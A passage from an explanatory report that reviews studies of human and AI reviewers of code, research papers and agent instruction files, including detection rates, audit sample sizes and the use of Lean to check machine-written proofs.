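| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The table assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If a quarter of a company's work would fail and auditors recognised only 70% of failures, the company would need 24 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding at least one. Where failures are rare, the paper recommends also auditing some work that shows warning signs, such as little evidence of human review.

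An audit doesn't measure how many flaws reviewers catch. A team might understand its code well and still miss a wrong number, or approve flawless code that none of its members could explain. But people who can't explain how a change works are presumably less likely to notice when it is wrong. Audits might also encourage more careful reading. The paper cites an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

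Nobody has tried comprehension audits yet. The paper proposes a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. If all 22 teams passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13%, even with perfect auditors. The paper acknowledges that a pilot without failures also wouldn't show whether the teams understood their work or the audit was too easy. One way to find out would be to include a few people who had no part in the work but had spent a day studying it with an AI system, without telling the auditors. If those people passed too, the audit would be too easy.

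## Using AI reviewers to decide what people read

An AI reviewer can read a whole proposal and mark the places that look wrong, so that a person with limited time can start there. Random sampling, by contrast, uses no clues about where the flaws are. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 84% of pull requests had an automated review by April 2026.

How much this helps depends on what the person does with the unmarked parts. Suppose an AI reviewer marks half of the flaws, the person confirms 90% of those, and she also finds a share *u* of the flaws it didn't mark. Together they catch

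0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *u*

If she would catch 40% of the flaws alone and reads the unmarked parts as carefully as before, she catches 65% in total. If she stops reading the unmarked parts, she catches 45%, only slightly more than she would alone. With a weaker AI reviewer that marks only 30% of the flaws, ignoring the unmarked parts would lower her total to 27%, which is less than she would catch without the AI.

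### Trials of people with AI help

To see where people look when they have such help, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recorded 29 developers reviewing Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 flaws across 12 programs. Developers reviewed some programs alone, some with a review by GPT-4, and some with a review that named every planted flaw. The researchers wrote this last kind of review but told participants it was automatic.

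Developers kept 89% of the points that GPT-4 raised and concentrated on the lines it had commented on, while people without help commented on much more varied places. Those with GPT-4's review reported more low-severity problems than people working alone, but no more high-severity ones. They were no more confident in their reviews and no faster. Even the perfect review saved no time, because people had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code.

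With only 24 reviews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit for serious flaws. Most of the planted flaws concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, rather than wrong behaviour, and GPT-4 is now out of date. The effect on where people looked may still hold with better models, since it appeared with the perfect reviews as well as GPT-4's.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI reported a different benefit from pairing people with AI. They trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and rate critiques of the altered answers, then trained the model to write critiques that would get high ratings. Contractors who reviewed code alone took about 50 minutes per answer and caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT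 did.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than those who worked alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer that didn't exist. The contractors therefore contributed mainly by removing false alarms. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

The planted bugs were probably harder to find than real ones, although Musa and others had objected that planted flaws are easier. Contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues describe the planted bugs as harder for people to catch than the bugs contractors had noticed in ordinary work.

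FactReview, a newer system for checking research papers, produced a much larger gain. It splits a paper into separate claims, compares them with earlier literature and the paper's derivations and code, and runs the code when it can. Its report gives a verdict on each claim and links it to the evidence. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 36 papers with ten graduate students who had reviewing experience.

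The students first worked alone, listing the claims in each paper and judging them. On average they found 68.3% of the claims in a list that combined theirs with FactReview's, while FactReview found 88.1%. Of the claims they listed, the students marked more than half as unverified. In a second stage, three students reviewed each paper, one alone, one with a report from the general AI agent Codex, and one with a report from FactReview.

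| | Alone | With Codex | With FactReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known issues found per paper | 5.6 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Minutes per paper | 95.6 | 33.7 | 24.8 |
| Known issues found per hour | 3.5 | 12.6 | 22.7 |

The true advantage over working alone is probably smaller than reported, because FactReview's own software proposed the claims from which annotators built the list of known issues. The annotators removed mistakes and added claims the software had missed, but flaws that FactReview tends to overlook were still more likely to be missing from the list. The results also leave out false alarms.

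The students didn't pass on everything that FactReview flagged. Yue and colleagues drew the 36 papers from a set of 60, and their totals imply that those 60 had an average of at least 22 known issues each. FactReview flagged 77% of these, or about 17 per paper, but students who had its report named 9.4. They may have picked the most important issues, combined several into one comment, or wrongly dismissed some.

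Length and density may explain why FactReview saved time when even a perfect code review did not. A developer can read a 200-line program in full with or without help. The 60 papers averaged about 120 claims each, and checking some of those claims meant finding other papers or running code, which FactReview had already done. None of these trials gave people the same kind of help with both short and long proposals, so this remains a guess.

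### Wrong code that AI reviewers accept

Much newer models still miss many flaws when the code looks right. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests for such fixes, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later recheck. The models could read the project's files, run the code and write their own tests.

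The models accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, accepted 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort, where a review cost about 12 cents. In 18 of its low-effort reviews, it produced no reasoning before its verdict. It approved the code in all 18, and the code was wrong in six of them.

These rates may make the models look worse than they are. Another AI model judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have required something that wasn't in the original problem report, so some of the approvals may have been right. Nobody has checked that judgement by hand. The sample also left out changes that failed the usual tests, and those changes are presumably easier to reject.

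Even at these rates, an AI reviewer could help choose what a person reads. Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes that pass the usual tests and 167 of them are wrong, the share that Shen and colleagues calculated for Django fixes from the stricter tests. At high effort, Opus 5.5 would reject about 91 of the wrong changes and 48 of the correct ones. A person who read those 139 changes would see about 91 wrong ones, compared with about 23 if she read 139 at random.

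About 76 of the 861 changes that the model accepted, or one in eleven, would still be wrong. People should therefore also read a random sample of the accepted changes, as with the payment changes in the previous section.

Asking the same model for a second opinion would probably add little. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus 5.5's high-effort reviews, none of the verdicts changed.

### Concerns that AI reviewers rarely raise

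Running the code can't show whether a rule should exist. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), Yang, He and Zhou studied reviews of instruction files, which tell AI agents in plain language how to work on a software project, for example which commands to run or which folders never to touch.

The researchers gathered 1,912 concerns that people had raised about changes to these files, then gave three AI review tools the same changes along with the full project. Each tool raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and together they raised 6.9%. They raised none of the 38 concerns about invented content, such as instructions that referred to a folder the project didn't contain, although they had the files needed to check.

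In the projects' own reviews, about 25% of people's comments pointed out something missing, compared with 5% of AI comments. Spelling, formatting or layout was the subject of 19% of AI comments and 3% of people's. If people used AI comments to choose which lines to read, they might spend their time on misspelled words and never ask whether the project needed the file.

The low percentages are not detection rates. Yang and colleagues counted only concerns that people had raised, so a tool got no credit for a correct objection that nobody else had thought of. Some of the concerns were also matters of preference, such as whether a project wanted agents to use a certain feature. But the authors of the changes acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed, so most of them seem to have mattered. (This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the author's response as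 one sign that a concern was valid.)

AI tools do better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one test in which single tools reached 20 to 32% and another in which the best tool reached 73 to 77%. The wide gap suggests that the result depends heavily on which flaws each test counts.

AI comments that raise nothing important also take up reviewers' time. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects on GitHub merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only AI tools had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had. They attribute the gap partly to noise. In 60% of the abandoned pull requests with only AI comments, no more than 30% of the comments raised an important problem. But they didn't measure noise in the merged pull requests, where it could have been just as high. Some of the pull requests that no person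 commented on may also have been ones that nobody wanted.

### Errors that people would not have looked for

The tests so far mostly measure whether AI reviewers find flaws that people already know about. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues also counted the points that only AI reviewers raised. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, with the original referees' reports, and had three AI models write up to five criticisms of each paper. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, written by people and AI models, of papers in the scientists' own fields.

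Of the AI reviewers' points, 26% were ones that no referee had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Some came from work that referees rarely have time for. In a physics paper, an AI reviewer compared an equation with the authors' code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two methods the authors had used. The scientist who assessed this point was impressed and said that checking code "would consume a substantial amount of time". Half of the papers came with at least 18 code files.

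The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best referees. The scientists judged 82 to 86% of the AI reviewers' points correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated referee on each paper. The scientists most often complained that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. One AI reviewer objected that a particle physics paper didn't provide enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but CERN, the laboratory behind the paper, normally keeps that material internal. But the AI reviewers' correct points were more likely to be important.

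Adding one AI reviewer to a panel seems about as useful as adding one person, judging by how much their points overlap with a referee's. One referee raised about 26% of another referee's points, and one AI reviewer raised about 27%. If all these points were flaws and the referees worked independently, the two-reviewer formula would put each referee's detection rate at about 26%, close to the 29 to 33% of major flaws that the *BMJ*'s reviewers caught. The true rate may be higher, since editors often choose referees with different expertise.

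A second and third AI reviewer would add less, because the AI reviewers repeated each other. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from AI models and 3% of pairs from people. Together, the three AI reviewers raised only 46% of the referees' points.

The study had no list of the papers' flaws, so it can't give a detection rate for either people or AI models. The referees also didn't see the AI reviews. If they had, they might have concentrated on the marked places, as the developers did in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. A referee could avoid this by writing her own report before opening the AI review. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the specialists who checked research reports judged the claims first in this way, and corrected many of their mistakes afterwards. But none of these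 studies compared reading the AI review first with reading it last.

### Whole papers and single pages

AI reviewers can read a 300-page proposal in minutes, but they may miss more in long documents than in short ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on SPOT, a collection of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted. When models received the whole paper, the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among those 91.

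For 36 of the cases, the researchers then gave five models only the page that contained the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rate rose by 13.5 percentage points and o3's by 8.5. Two other models gained about two points, and one didn't improve. The researchers left out errors in proofs and errors that spanned several sections, because a single page might not contain enough information to find them.

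The flaw stayed the same here while the length changed, which is close to the experiment that nobody seems to have run on human code reviewers. But the result could come from a limit similar to a person's lack of time. If a model lists about five errors however much it reads, its list is more likely to include the right one when it reads one page than when it reads twenty. Kim and colleagues found something similar with a newer model, GPT-5.4. When they allowed it 15 points per paper instead of five, it raised 42% of the referees' best points, up from 27%, and its points were no less accurate.

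Giving an AI reviewer one page at a time might therefore help, and a separate pass over the whole paper could look for flaws that involve more than one part. But Son and colleagues tested only pages known to contain an error. If a 20-page paper has one error and the model reports three false alarms on every page, a person would have to sort through 60 false alarms to find the real error.

Newer models miss fewer flaws in whole papers. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and planted 90 mistakes in copies of five AI research papers. The checker caught 60% of them. They also ran it on published papers, examined 316 of the mistakes it reported, and judged 83% to be real. The comparison with o3 is rough because the planted mistakes differed from SPOT's errors.

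The checker caught 67% of the planted mistakes in mathematics but only 54% of the incorrect cross-references, though there were so few of each that the difference could be due to chance. The contracts in *ContractScrub* also contain incorrect cross-references, and AI models missed many of the errors in those contracts too.

AI reviewers can also raise false alarms when they lose track of a long document. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists complained 37 times that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it. One AI reviewer said an air pollution study had ignored a known bias in its data, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation. When material exceeds an AI agent's memory limit, the agent replaces it with a summary that may leave out such details. Kim and colleagues blame this for the errors, which is plausible, but they didn't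 compare short papers with long ones.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do all the checking. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. An AI reviewer might overlook a bad step on page 200, but Lean rejects any proof that contains one, however long the proof is.

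In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45% of them came with code that a computer could check. The other 400 or so had no such code. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

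Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign in one of its steps, but it would accept a theorem stated with a wrong sign as long as the proof established the theorem as written. A person therefore still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. Suppose a theorem says that every number of a certain kind is the sum of two primes, but the file defines "prime" so that it accidentally includes 9. The proof could be flawless, yet the theorem wouldn't mean what mathematicians would take it to mean.

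Ordinary notation can mislead readers too. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers include no negatives. Readers should also check which assumptions the proof relies on, which Lean can list automatically.

This can save a person a lot of reading. Suppose a theorem and its definitions take up 100 lines and the proof another 10,000. In the fixed-time model, a person with an hour would catch about 2% of the flaws if she had to read everything, but 91% of the flaws in the theorem and definitions if she read only those. The proof could grow to a million lines without giving her any more to read. The saving is smaller when a theorem needs many new definitions, because she has to read them all.

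Few other proposals allow this, because it requires an exact statement of what would make the proposal correct. For some code, a programmer could write such a statement, for example that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, and a program could prove that the code follows this rule for every customer. But most software has no complete description of what it should do, so programmers rely on tests that cover only some cases. The wrong Django changes had all passed such tests.

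A program could also confirm that a contract defines every term it uses, but it could not determine whether the buyer should accept a contract that defines "Delivery Date" as the day the parts leave the factory. For a grant application, nobody can specify in advance what would prove that the research is worth funding.
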